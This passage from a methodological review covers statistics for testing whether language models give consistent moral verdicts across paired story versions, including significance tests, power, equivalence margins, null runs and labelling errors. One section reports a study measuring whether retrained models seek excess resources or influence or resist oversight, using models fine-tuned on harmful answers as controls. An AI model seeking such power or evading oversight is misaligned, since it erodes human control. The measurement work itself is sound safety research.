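It then flags that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value. Suppose 40 of the 200 pairs reverse completely, as they would for Model A, and the researcher has five answers per version. Each reversal has a p-value of 0.0079. The threshold for the 40th-smallest p-value is 40/200 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the procedure flags all 40 pairs, while Bonferroni's method flags none.

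*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that includes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and Holm's method. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer results. Chandrahas applied it to all 36 pairwise differences between nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

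*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports its multiple comparisons in unusual detail for a moral-testing study. The study put 20 dilemmas to ten models in many question forms and measured how strongly each model favored features such as the word "yes" or the first printed option. Of 276 intervals, 139 excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. After Holm's correction and a minimum effect size were applied, 20 of the 23 model configurations still showed at least one of these biases.

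Flagged pairs usually look more inconsistent than they are, because sampling noise helps some of them pass the threshold. The researcher can screen all 200 pairs with a modest $K$, then collect 80 or 90 fresh answers per version for the few she wants to describe individually.

### Shifts in one direction

If every pair changes the same thing, such as the narrator's sex or an added expression of guilt, the rates may shift in the same direction across pairs. The researcher subtracts one observed rate from the other in each pair, keeps the sign, and averages the 200 differences. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves that average, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{200}$. An average more than about two standard errors from zero is significant. Chandrahas's library also offers a version of the test that makes no assumption about the distribution's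 shape. It randomly flips the sign of each difference many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

With one answer per version, the equivalent is McNemar's test, which ignores every pair whose verdicts agree. If $b$ pairs flip from "wrong" to "not wrong" and $c$ pairs flip the other way, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

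When there are few flips, an exact version of the test treats each one as a coin toss. With 40 flips, a split of 30 to 10 gives p = 0.002, and the most even split that reaches significance is 27 to 13.

McNemar's test doesn't detect flips that cancel out. Its null hypothesis is that flips are equally common in both directions, which is true of Model A if 20 of its 40 reversals go each way. The statistic is then 0 and the p-value is 1, although the city completely determines the verdict in 40 stories. Adding pairs doesn't help, because the counts in both directions grow together. Collecting many answers per version and averaging the signed shifts across stories doesn't help either, because the shifts also cancel.

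McNemar's test also requires the researcher to obtain both verdicts in the same way. If she compares a single answer with a majority of three, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, chance alone may flip more verdicts in one direction than the other, so an uneven split would not prove an effect.

### Shifts in either direction

To detect inconsistency that has no common direction, the researcher can estimate the excess flip rate for each pair, average the estimates over all 200 pairs, and use a permutation test to check whether chance could produce an average that large.

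If the city has no effect on a story's verdicts, the ten Leeds answers and ten Bristol answers are 20 draws from one distribution, and every way of splitting them into two groups of ten is equally likely. A computer pools the 20 answers to each story, deals them at random into two new groups of ten, and recalculates the average excess, repeating this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of all these averages, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one. The shuffling has to stay within each pair because even a perfectly consistent model has different verdict probabilities for different stories.

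This test needs at least two answers per version. With only one, swapping the two answers never changes whether they disagree, so every shuffle gives the same flip rate. Two answers per version are enough to detect Model A's systematic inconsistency. If both Leeds answers are "wrong" and both Bristol answers are "not wrong", a shuffle keeps them separated one time in three. The chance that all 40 reversed pairs stay separated in the same shuffle is $(1/3)^{40}$, or less than one in a billion billion. No single pair could be significant with so few answers, but the result across all 200 pairs is clearly significant.

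A significant result means only that the model treats the versions of some of these 200 stories differently. To estimate how a new set of stories would turn out, the researcher needs an interval that reflects how much the excess varies from story to story, which she can get by resampling whole stories.

### More answers or more scenarios

Miller splits the variance of a test score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since a model does better on some than on others, and the other from the random draw of each answer. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance with $K$ answers per question is $(1 + 2/K)/3$ of the variance with one. Two answers reduce it by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but the reduction can never exceed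 two thirds.

Miller extends the split to a comparison of two models on the same questions, and the same algebra works for one model on two versions of a case. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the true probability shifts between pairs, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over all the prompts. The number of pairs that gives 80% power to detect an average shift of $\delta$ is then

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\omega^2 + 2\sigma^2/K}{\delta^2}$$

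Miller uses this formula to recommend at least 1,000 questions for a new test. In the worked example behind that advice, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. But the variances and correlation Miller assumes give 1/12, which lowers the number to 727.

The table shows what the researcher could detect with 200 pairs and 80% power. The figures are the author's approximations and assume that $\sigma^2$ is 0.10, as it is for Model B. For shifts in one direction, they also assume that the individual shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points. For shifts in either direction, they assume that every pair moves by the same number of points, some up and others down.

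| Answers per version | Total answers | Smallest average shift in one direction | Smallest shift in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1 points | No test possible |
| 2 | 800 | 6.6 points | 18 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4.4 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3.4 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 8,000 | 2.8 points | 5 points |

Ten answers per version seems reasonable here. Doubling that to 20 would improve the first kind of detection by only 0.6 points. If the researcher cared only about the average shift, she could use the same 4,000 answers for 2,000 pairs, with one answer per version, and detect a shift of 2.9 points. But people have to check every pair, which usually costs more than extra answers. She also couldn't test for shifts that cancel out with only one answer per version.

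These calculations need values for $\omega^2$ and $\sigma^2$, which a pilot study can supply. Wang recommends estimating answer noise from the disagreements within each question instead of from the spread of a few overall scores. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, estimates from the overall scores have about 500 times the variance. To estimate question noise, Wang recommends subtracting the answer noise that remains in an average of a few answers, a correction similar to the one in the excess flip rate. Without this step, the estimate of question noise in a comparison of two models with five answers per question was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

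Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise when two models take the same capability test. One reason is that similar models tend to find the same questions hard. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. But the balance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

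None of the moral studies discussed so far reports the same split for paired verdicts, but some measured one part of it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found an average normalized entropy of 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3 on repeated answers, so a value of $K$ that suits one model may be too small for another. We might expect answer noise to dominate when one model judges two nearly identical stories, because most true shifts should be small. It would not dominate in a case like the 99-point spread between paraphrases that Libert and colleagues found for Claude.

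The closest measurement is in Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compared versions of the same model before and after extra training. The questions tested whether the model would take more resources, access or influence than its task needs. In six comparisons, the models' own randomness accounted for 73–96% of the variability of a single paired reply. Real differences that varied from question to question accounted for at most 25%, and the model that labelled the replies accounted for the rest. Each of Kaplan's pairs compared two models on the same question, whereas a moral test compares one model's replies to two versions of a question.

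### When one scenario yields several variants

The sample-size formula treats the 200 pairs as independent, but they are not if the researcher makes five edits to each of 40 stories. A model that is uncertain about one story may change its answer on all five edits, so the fifth edit adds less information than a new story would.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. If $d_{i,c}$ is the shift in pair $i$ of story $c$, and $\bar d$ is the average shift over all $n$ pairs, the clustered standard error is

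$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (d_{i,c} - \bar d)(d_{j,c} - \bar d)}$$

The added term multiplies together the deviations of each two pairs from the same story. If they tend to deviate in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With $m$ pairs per story and a correlation of $r$ between their shifts, the variance is $1 + (m-1)r$ times the variance for independent pairs. With five pairs per story and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, so the 200 pairs carry as much information as about 67 independent ones.

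Corrections this large occur in practice. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Kaplan tested 30 questions, each in six paraphrases written by another language model. The correlation between answers to the same question as much as tripled the variance of a comparison.

Repeating a prompt makes the result for that dilemma more precise, but it doesn't make the set of dilemmas more representative of moral questions in general. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* uses 1.35 million model calls, but calculates its confidence intervals by resampling at most 18 dilemmas. With so few dilemmas, even these intervals are slightly too narrow. In a simulation based on the study's data, 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

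### Showing that a difference is small

Finding no significant shift is weak evidence that a model is consistent, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real shift. The supplement to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* makes this point about the main text, which calls GPT-5.4-mini "genuinely robust" to the answer word. The estimated effect was −0.03 on a scale where a model's moral stance runs from −1 to 1, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.09. That range includes effects of a size that the study treats as important in other models.

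In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the average shift is too large to ignore, rather than that it is zero. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest shift she is willing to ignore, such as 5 percentage points. She then tests whether the average shift is significantly above −5 and significantly below +5, each at the 0.05 level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

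Under the assumptions of the earlier table, ten answers per version give an interval of about 2 points on either side of the estimate, so any observed average within 3 points of zero would pass. With one answer per version, the interval extends 5.3 points on either side, so even an observed average of exactly zero would not pass.

The researcher should set the margin before collecting data. Otherwise, she can choose one that makes her result look good. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, set a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the main run. The later study of drift used 5 percentage points as a reference, which Kaplan acknowledges was not fixed in advance. One retrained model in that study gave aligned answers 1.2 percentage points less often than its comparison model, with a 90% interval from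 −2.9 to 0.9, which lies within the margin. Another differed by 4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to 0.3, which extends beyond the margin. Neither difference was significant at the usual level, but only the first result supports a claim that the two models behave alike.

A margin is also useful when a result is significant. Wang points out that with enough answers per question, a model that is right 61% of the time on every question differs significantly from one that is right 60% of the time. A moral test with a very large $K$ will likewise show statistically significant shifts that are too small to matter to anyone asking for advice.

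A model whose shifts cancel out across pairs, such as Model A, could still pass an equivalence test on the average shift. To catch this, the researcher can also test the average excess flip rate and require its upper limit to fall below, for example, 1 point. That limit would still allow complete reversals in two of the 200 pairs, so she should look at individual pairs as well.

### Null runs and positive controls

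The calculations so far assume that everything between the prompt and the final statistic works as intended. A null run checks this. The researcher collects ten more answers to each Leeds version, files them as if they were answers to the Bristol version, and passes them through the same software, verdict labelling and analysis as the real pairs. The true difference is zero for every pair, so any consistent difference must come from the procedure. For 200 scenarios, this requires 2,000 extra answers.

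Kaplan had every model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. On questions about resources and influence, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 model configurations, which is what chance would produce. It excluded zero for 1 configuration on questions about accepting human oversight and for none on harmful requests. The two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the resources and influence questions, so a reported drift of that size from a single set of answers would mean little.

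A null run can also reveal software faults. Kaplan's study of output quality included a speed-up technique that, in theory, does not change the distribution of a model's answers. Any difference in judged quality therefore pointed to a fault in the implementation, and Kaplan found two faults this way.

The null run should follow the same schedule as the real test. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model gave results up to about 3 points apart on different servers. If the researcher collects all the Leeds answers on Monday and all the Bristol answers on Thursday, a change in the service could look like an effect of the city. Splitting Monday's answers at random into two halves would not reveal this problem, because both halves come from the same day. It is better to alternate the versions and the null answers throughout the test.

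The researcher also needs a positive control, a case with a known difference that the test should detect, because a procedure that always reported zero would pass every null run. Kaplan created such differences by training two small models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. When allowed to reason before replying, Qwen3.5-9B trained only on harmful answers gave aligned answers to the questions about resources and influence 12 points less often than the same model trained only on correct ones. A preliminary run had suggested a difference of about 18 points. Kaplan chose this group of questions partly because of that large result, and wrote new questions for the main study.

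A positive control has to use the same settings as the main test, because its result can depend heavily on them. When three quarters of the training answers in the control were harmful, Kaplan detected no change with reasoning on, but with reasoning off the same model's rate of aligned answers fell by 30 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because nearly all the answers were aligned with reasoning on, which left little room to see a difference, but Kaplan argues that this cannot explain most of it.

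A researcher can make a positive control for a paired moral test without training a model. Suppose the model answers "wrong" 90% of the time when Dana simply fails to turn up, and 10% of the time when she warned her brother a week earlier and he found someone else to help. If the researcher gives each Bristol answer a one-in-four chance of being replaced by an answer to the second story, the probability of "wrong" falls from 0.90 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. She can then check that her analysis recovers this shift of exactly 20 points. She can also check her power calculations by replacing more or fewer answers to produce larger or smaller shifts.

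### Errors in labelling the verdicts

If a second model labels the verdicts, its mistakes affect all these tests. Suppose it recognises a "wrong" verdict with probability $s$ and mistakes a "not wrong" verdict for "wrong" with probability $f$. A true verdict probability of $p$ then appears as $f + (s-f)p$, and the observed shift is

$$(s-f)(p-q)$$

In a check, Kaplan's labelling model for medical advice labelled every correct answer safe but recognised only 77% of the harmful answers. With the same error rates, a true shift from 0.8 to 0.6 in a moral test would appear as a shift from 0.62 to 0.46. The excess flip rate would fall from 4 points to 2.4, and detecting the difference in a single pair would take about 160 answers per version instead of 80.

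Labelling the same answers twice reveals only random labelling errors. Kaplan's main labelling model gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and its inconsistency accounted for 2–16% of the variability in the comparisons. But a model that always misreads hedged answers as "wrong" would repeat that error every time. To find consistent errors, people have to label a sample of answers without seeing the model's labels.

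Kaplan argues that a labelling model's biases cancel when it treats both sides of a comparison alike, but it may not do so in a paired moral test. If the answers mention the city and the labelling model labels the Bristol ones more harshly, a shift will appear even if the tested model is consistent. The researcher cannot detect this bias with a null run, because all its answers are about Leeds. To check for it, the researcher can swap the city names in a sample of answers and have the labelling model label them again, which should leave every label unchanged.

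Simple verdicts are much easier to label than fine-grained ones. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, models stated their decisions in free text, and judge models from two families labelled them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer took a side. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, human readers and the labelling model agreed on only about half of the free answers with five labels.

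How a researcher handles answers without a clear verdict can change the conclusions. When Kaplan set aside replies that took no position, the large effects remained but three marginal ones were no longer significant. Dropping answers that software cannot read can also bias the results. In the yes-no study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort often put its answer in bold with a full stop, and a strict text search rejected it. The share of readable answers ranged from 44% to 78% across question forms and was higher for dilemmas where the model strongly favored one answer. Excluding the unreadable answers would have removed uncertain cases more often than settled ones, so the researcher should report the share of unreadable answers separately for each version.

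## What the studies share and which scores can be compared

Few studies of moral consistency include all these checks, and their settings differ so much that their main scores can rarely be compared. The table below lists the main studies described so far and two more. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions between a model's answers within one school of moral thought. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, asked models how strongly they agreed with statements about utilitarianism.

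| Study | Answers per prompt | Temperature | Verdict options | Self-disagreement measured? | Subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Up to 10 or 20 per person | None (people) | 2 | Yes | No pairs compared |
| Scherrer and colleagues | 5 or 10 | 1 | 2 | Yes, as entropy | Yes, but with no correction for few answers |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | 1 to each paraphrase | Several, in a side test | Free text | Only in the side test | No |
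| Kwon and colleagues | Token probabilities | 1 | 2 | Yes, as entropy | No pairs compared |
| Marraffini and colleagues | 10 | 0.5 | 7 | No, mixed with other variation | No |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 3 to the original, 1 to each edit | 0.4 | 5 | Yes | No, reported as a noise floor |
| Sauter and Schirmer | 10 | 1 | 2 | Indirectly, as boundary mass | No |
| Kilov and colleagues | 3 | 1 or the provider's default | Free list of features | No | No |
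| Libert and colleagues | 100 | 0.7 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | 1 | Not given in the main text | Free text turned into logic | No | No |

Only Scherrer and colleagues and Libert and colleagues separate sampling noise from differences between versions, and only Libert and colleagues correct for the number of answers. Sauter and Schirmer use the same protocol as Scherrer and colleagues, but no other pair of studies in the table shares one.

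### Contradictions between single answers

Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and her child says he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. In another, a manager must divide a library budget between busy branches and small ones.

For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts in the spirit of each of three schools of ethics. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism judges them by their outcomes, and virtue ethics looks at the character of the person acting. Three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered each of the 36 prompts once. Human annotators and software built on Google's Gemini turned every answer into statements of formal logic. The researchers then compared the three answers each model gave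 for the same scenario and school.

The 78% is seven pairs out of nine, from the dementia scenario with deontological prompts. It is the highest of 12 combinations of scenario and school. Adding up all the published results gives 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or 18%. (The overall averages printed for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 0.22 and 0.1375, don't match the individual results, which give 0.19 and 0.08.)

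We cannot tell from this design how much of the inconsistency is chance, because no model answered the same prompt twice. Chance alone could produce the overall rate. A model that gives one of two verdicts with probability 0.9 on every prompt disagrees with itself on 18% of pairs. The highest rate among 12 small samples is also bound to look extreme. With three answers and two possible verdicts, a single odd answer makes two of the three pairs disagree. The author calculates that three models with the same 0.9 probability on every prompt would reach 67% in at least one of the 12 combinations about one time in five.

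Some of the prompts also differ in ways that should affect the answer. One utilitarian prompt about the library claims that funding small rural branches would do far more good than adding convenience for city dwellers. Another claims that spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian who accepted these claims would give different advice in the two cases. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that such differences in implied utility may explain the contradictions, but they still count the contradictions as inconsistency.

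At least one pair of answers counted as contradictory is not a contradiction in the usual sense, because both answers can be true. Responding to the first two deontological prompts about dementia, Llama calls the question complex and says the comforting lie may be an act of compassion. It concludes in one answer that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in the other that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers write both conclusions in the form "right if and only if" and point out that the two conditions don't mean the same thing, but both conditions can hold together. All three of Llama's pairs in this combination count as contradictory, so this pair is part of the 78%.

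The missing baseline would be easy to collect, because anyone can download these models. Sampling twenty answers to each prompt from each model would produce 2,160 answers. The researchers could then translate pairs of answers to the same prompt into logic, and the rate of contradictions within those pairs would measure the combined effect of sampling noise and translation errors.

### Ratings on a seven-point scale

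Marraffini and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding a consistent moral preference in 25 of 30 measurements. They used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists developed for people. Respondents rate its nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements are about helping strangers as much as oneself, for instance by giving away money one doesn't need. The other four are about harming some people to help a larger number, for instance by accepting the deaths of innocent people as collateral damage.

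Fifteen models, all now out of date, rated every statement ten times under each of six versions of the instructions. The models could reason before answering. Some versions reversed the scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree", and the researchers converted those ratings back before averaging. Each model's ratings on each of the two groups of statements counted as one measurement, for a total of 30.

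A measurement counted as consistent if the variance of its 240 or 300 ratings was below a cut-off, which the researchers chose by looking at a histogram. That variance combines three things:

$$\text{total} = \text{between statements} + \text{between instruction forms} + \text{between repeated answers}$$

Variance between repeated answers is sampling noise, and variance between instruction forms is systematic inconsistency. Variance between statements may be neither, because a model can sensibly agree with one statement and reject another. The published standard deviations combine all three, so we can't tell what share of the five failures is due to chance, or how much noise the 25 successes contain.

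The cut-off is also lenient. The measurements that passed had standard deviations of up to 1.85, and those that failed had 2.28 or more. A model that picked numbers from 1 to 7 at random would have a standard deviation of 2.0, so it could pass as having a consistent moral preference, depending on where the cut-off lies between 1.85 and 2.28.

A failure is also hard to interpret. On the statements about helping strangers, Falcon-40B's ratings had an average of 4.27 and a standard deviation of 2.76. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 2.99, and these figures imply that at least 70% of the ratings were 1s or 7s. The model may have output the two extremes at random, or it may have tended to select the same position on the list, which would produce "strongly agree" in some forms and "strongly disagree" in the reversed ones. A statistical test found that ratings differed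 between instruction forms by more than chance (p = 0.022), so some of the variation is probably systematic. Marraffini and colleagues have made their data public, and ten ratings per prompt are enough to separate the three parts of the variance.

They also wrote 90 new statements and tested nine of the models on them to check whether the results depended on the original nine statements. In an equivalence test, the difference in average rating was significantly smaller than 1 point in 17 of 18 comparisons. That margin is generous, because they treat Mixtral's average of 4.21 as significantly different from the human average of 3.65, a gap of only 0.56. The test also compares only average ratings, so it doesn't show how consistent a model's ratings were.

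### A floor without a ceiling

Kilov and colleagues used MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 cases, to compare lists of moral features. The benchmark has a calibrated floor for each model, which is the average similarity between the model's lists for unrelated cases. If a model gave the same generic list for every case, its floor would be as high as its score. They also tested a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and several of its scores were at or below the average floor, so the measure can detect a model that loses track of the case.

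The study did not measure a ceiling from repeated answers to the identical clean case, so we can't tell how much of a model's shortfall from 1 is due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.855. If two sets of three answers to the same case scored 0.86, chance would explain about 97% of its shortfall. If they scored 0.95, chance would explain about a third.

One pattern in the results suggests that the ceiling is low. The researchers put a short story before some cases, such as an encounter with a drunk man at a railway station or a picnic in a park. They added irrelevant details to others or put an unrelated chat before them. Claude's average stayed between 0.845 and 0.858 whatever the distraction, and the other models' scores varied almost as little. Such different additions are unlikely to all have the same effect, so much of the shortfall probably comes from something every comparison shares,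 such as sampling noise.

Chance does not explain the study's other result. The number of features listed changed significantly in 34 of 40 combinations of model and distraction, after a Bonferroni correction. Both sides of each comparison had three answers, so sampling noise would have raised the number about as often as it lowered it. The published p-values don't show how large the changes were.

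The raw similarity scores are also hard to compare between models. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemma 4 31B both average about 0.85, but Qwen's floor is 0.69 and Gemma's is 0.57. Collecting more answers would probably raise the scores, because the method matches every feature with the most similar one in the other list, and a longer list has more candidates.

### The same four pairs under seven scores

Even studies that use clear verdicts summarise them with different scores, which can rank the same results differently. The next table shows the main scores for four invented pairs. The third pair is one of Model A's complete reversals, and the fourth is the earlier Model B example. Divergence and entropy are in bits.

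| Probability of "wrong" | Raw flip rate | Excess flip rate | Threshold flip | Probability shift | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Average entropy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 52% | 4 points | Yes | 20 points | 0.029 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.75 | 27.5% | 4 points | No | 20 points | 0.061 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 100 points | Yes | 100 points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
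| 0.887 and 0.887 | 20% | 0 points | No | 0 points | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

As in the temperature example, the top two pairs have the same shift and the same excess, but only the pair 0.6 and 0.4 counts as a threshold flip. That pair also has the higher raw flip rate, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about twice as large for 0.95 and 0.75. The divergence gives more weight to a shift near certainty, where "not wrong" goes from one answer in 20 to one in four. All of these rankings are valid, but the threshold flip is the right score for finding how often the majority advice changes, and the shift is the right one for counting how many people get different advice because of the city.

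Average entropy measures noise, not inconsistency. It is 0 for the complete reversal and about 0.5 for Model B, which treats both cities alike.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement between two raters, and here the two versions of a story take the raters' place. If $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

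A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement, $P_e$, is the agreement we would get if we kept the overall share of each verdict but shuffled the verdicts between stories. The word "chance" is misleading for a paired moral test, because $P_e$ has nothing to do with repeated answers to one prompt. If every story in a test has the same two probabilities, shuffling doesn't change the expected agreement, so kappa is 0 for all four rows and can't be used to tell a model that reverses every verdict from one with no systematic inconsistency.

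In a realistic test the stories differ, and kappa then depends heavily on the mix of verdicts. Suppose a model flips on 20 of 100 pairs, ten in each direction. If it answers "wrong" to both versions of 40 stories and "not wrong" to both versions of the other 40, kappa is 0.6. If the split is 79 "wrong" and 1 "not wrong" instead, the flip rate is the same but kappa is about −0.02.

### What each score depends on

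To compare a score between studies, we need to know how it is affected by study design choices unrelated to the model's consistency. In the next table, "no" under the number of answers means that the score's average value doesn't depend on that number, though fewer answers still make any score less precise.

| Score | Number of answers | Temperature | Number of verdict options | Share of near-even cases |
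|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flip rate, one answer per version | No | Yes | Yes | Strongly |
| Excess flip rate, corrected | No | Yes | Yes | Only through the size of the shifts |
| Threshold flip rate | Yes | Not for one-token verdicts | Yes | Strongly |
| Signed probability shift | No | Yes | One shift per verdict | Only through the size of the shifts |
| Unsigned probability shift | Yes | Yes | One shift per verdict | Yes, through noise |
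| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, smaller for the same shift |
| Average entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strongly |
| Cohen's kappa, one answer per version | No | Yes | Yes | Strongly |

The number of answers matters most for threshold flips, because researchers usually estimate them by comparing majority verdicts. With one answer per version, this comparison gives the raw flip rate. As the number of answers grows, the result approaches the true threshold flip rate. For the pair with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the observed majorities differ 52% of the time with one answer per version, 63% with 11 and 96% with 101. For 0.95 and 0.75, the rate falls from 27.5% to about 3% and then to almost nothing over the same numbers of answers. Sauter and Schirmer's "flip rate", based on 60 answers per version, is therefore a different quantity from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, which compares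 a single answer with the majority of three.

In a small sample, noise can also exceed the true Jensen-Shannon divergence. With ten answers per version and no real difference, the approximation used for question-form consistency gives an average of about 0.036 bits, which is more than the true value of 0.029 for the pair with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. This bias grows with the number of verdict options, reaching about 0.14 bits when five are in regular use.

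Merging verdict options changes every score that depends on them. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's check of the labels, kappa between the two human readers rose from 0.57 to 0.76 when five labels became two. An excess flip rate can move in either direction. Suppose a model blames the narrator, the other party or nobody with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on one version and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on the other. The excess is 12 points with three labels. It rises to 16 if we record only whether the model blames anyone, and falls to 4 if we record only whether it blames the narrator.

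Kappa depends strongly on the choice of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found 67.6% agreement between three ways of giving the instructions, with a kappa of 0.55. They had selected the cases so that GPT-4.1 gave each of four verdicts equally often. In the original posts, 55.6% of verdicts blame the other party, so more agreement would occur by chance and the same 67.6% would give a lower kappa.

The signed shift and the corrected excess flip rate are the best candidates for comparison, because on average neither depends on the number of answers and uncertain cases don't inflate them with noise. A study needs both, since signed shifts in opposite directions can cancel out and the excess flip rate doesn't show direction. If the study also reports the average self-disagreement, readers can recover the raw flip rate. Temperature still affects all of these scores.

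### What a study should publish

Readers don't have to accept an author's choice of score if they can recompute scores themselves. To do that, they need to know how many times each verdict occurred on each prompt. An average over question forms or over all statements is not enough, because it can hide results like Model D's in the marathon example.

Refusals and unreadable answers need their own columns, as in this invented record:

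| Version | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | Refused | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bristol | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If we drop the refusals, the share of "wrong" answers is 90% for Leeds and 75% for Bristol, a shift of 15 points. If we count a refusal as a third verdict, the share for Bristol is 60% and the shift doubles to 30 points. The estimated excess rises from −1.4 to 2.9 points. Either choice may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the final score can't work out what the other choice would have given.

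With such counts, a reader can also compare scores from studies with different numbers of answers. The excess flip rate needs no adjustment beyond its usual correction. For a biased score such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the reader can repeatedly draw ten answers per prompt at random from the larger study and average the scores over many draws.

Counts are only useful with the exact prompts, including any system prompt, and the full settings: the temperature, any limit on which tokens the model may draw, and whether it reasoned first and at what effort. Kilov and colleagues publish a table of settings for all eight models, but for five of them it lists the temperature as the provider's default without giving the number, and the provider can change that default. Anyone who repeats the study should record the actual value where the provider documents it.

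The model's name should identify one fixed version. Libert and colleagues tested only models that providers offer in pinned versions. Sauter and Schirmer list exact version names and the dates they downloaded or used each model. They also report that they ran the largest downloaded models with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but can slightly change a model's token scores. Publishing the time of each answer would also let readers check whether a service changed during the test.

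Finally, studies should make the raw answers available whenever software or another model reads the verdicts. Readers can calculate a different score from the counts, but they need the text of the answers to interpret the verdicts differently. This matters most for designs like the one by Nokhiz and colleagues, where people could reasonably translate the same answer into different logical statements.

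### Comparisons that remain unsafe

Full data cannot make two different sets of scenarios equivalent. Suppose one study uses contested cases and another uses easy ones, and both make the same edit to the same model. If the edit adds 1 to the score of the token "wrong", as in the earlier example, the excess is 5.3 points on a case with a verdict probability of 0.5 but only 0.1 points on a case with a probability of 0.95. The model would look more than 50 times as inconsistent in the first study, although the edit changes the token's score by the same amount in both.

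This problem affects even closely related studies. Sauter and Schirmer observe that today's models are more decisive than the ones Scherrer and colleagues tested. But their rule about annotator agreement left only 544 of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. They then dropped those that didn't suit any of their variations, which left 302, and reworded some of these. That selection could explain part of the difference. Their comparison of newer and older models on the same 302 scenarios avoids this weakness, and it also shows that newer releases from most providers keep to the rules more.

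Researchers could reduce the problem by adding a small shared set of pairs to every study. If two studies ran the same 50 pairs, a difference in their scores on those pairs could not come from the choice of scenarios, though the result would apply only to those 50.

Scores from different edits are also hard to compare. A change of city, a full rewrite and a move to the third person alter a text by very different amounts, and there is no common unit for the size of an edit. Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because a model could be steady on one task and not on another, even though a rating of agreement, a judgment of blame and an action in a simulated job may all count as verdicts. For models that reason before they answer, results at two temperatures can't be compared either.

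Comparisons between models and people need particular care. Sauter and Schirmer showed each of their 132 participants only one version of each scenario, to keep one answer from influencing another, and treated the group as a single respondent. The shift in the group's choices can fairly be compared with a model's average shift. But no participant answered the same version twice or saw both versions, so the survey can't measure human self-disagreement or a human flip rate.
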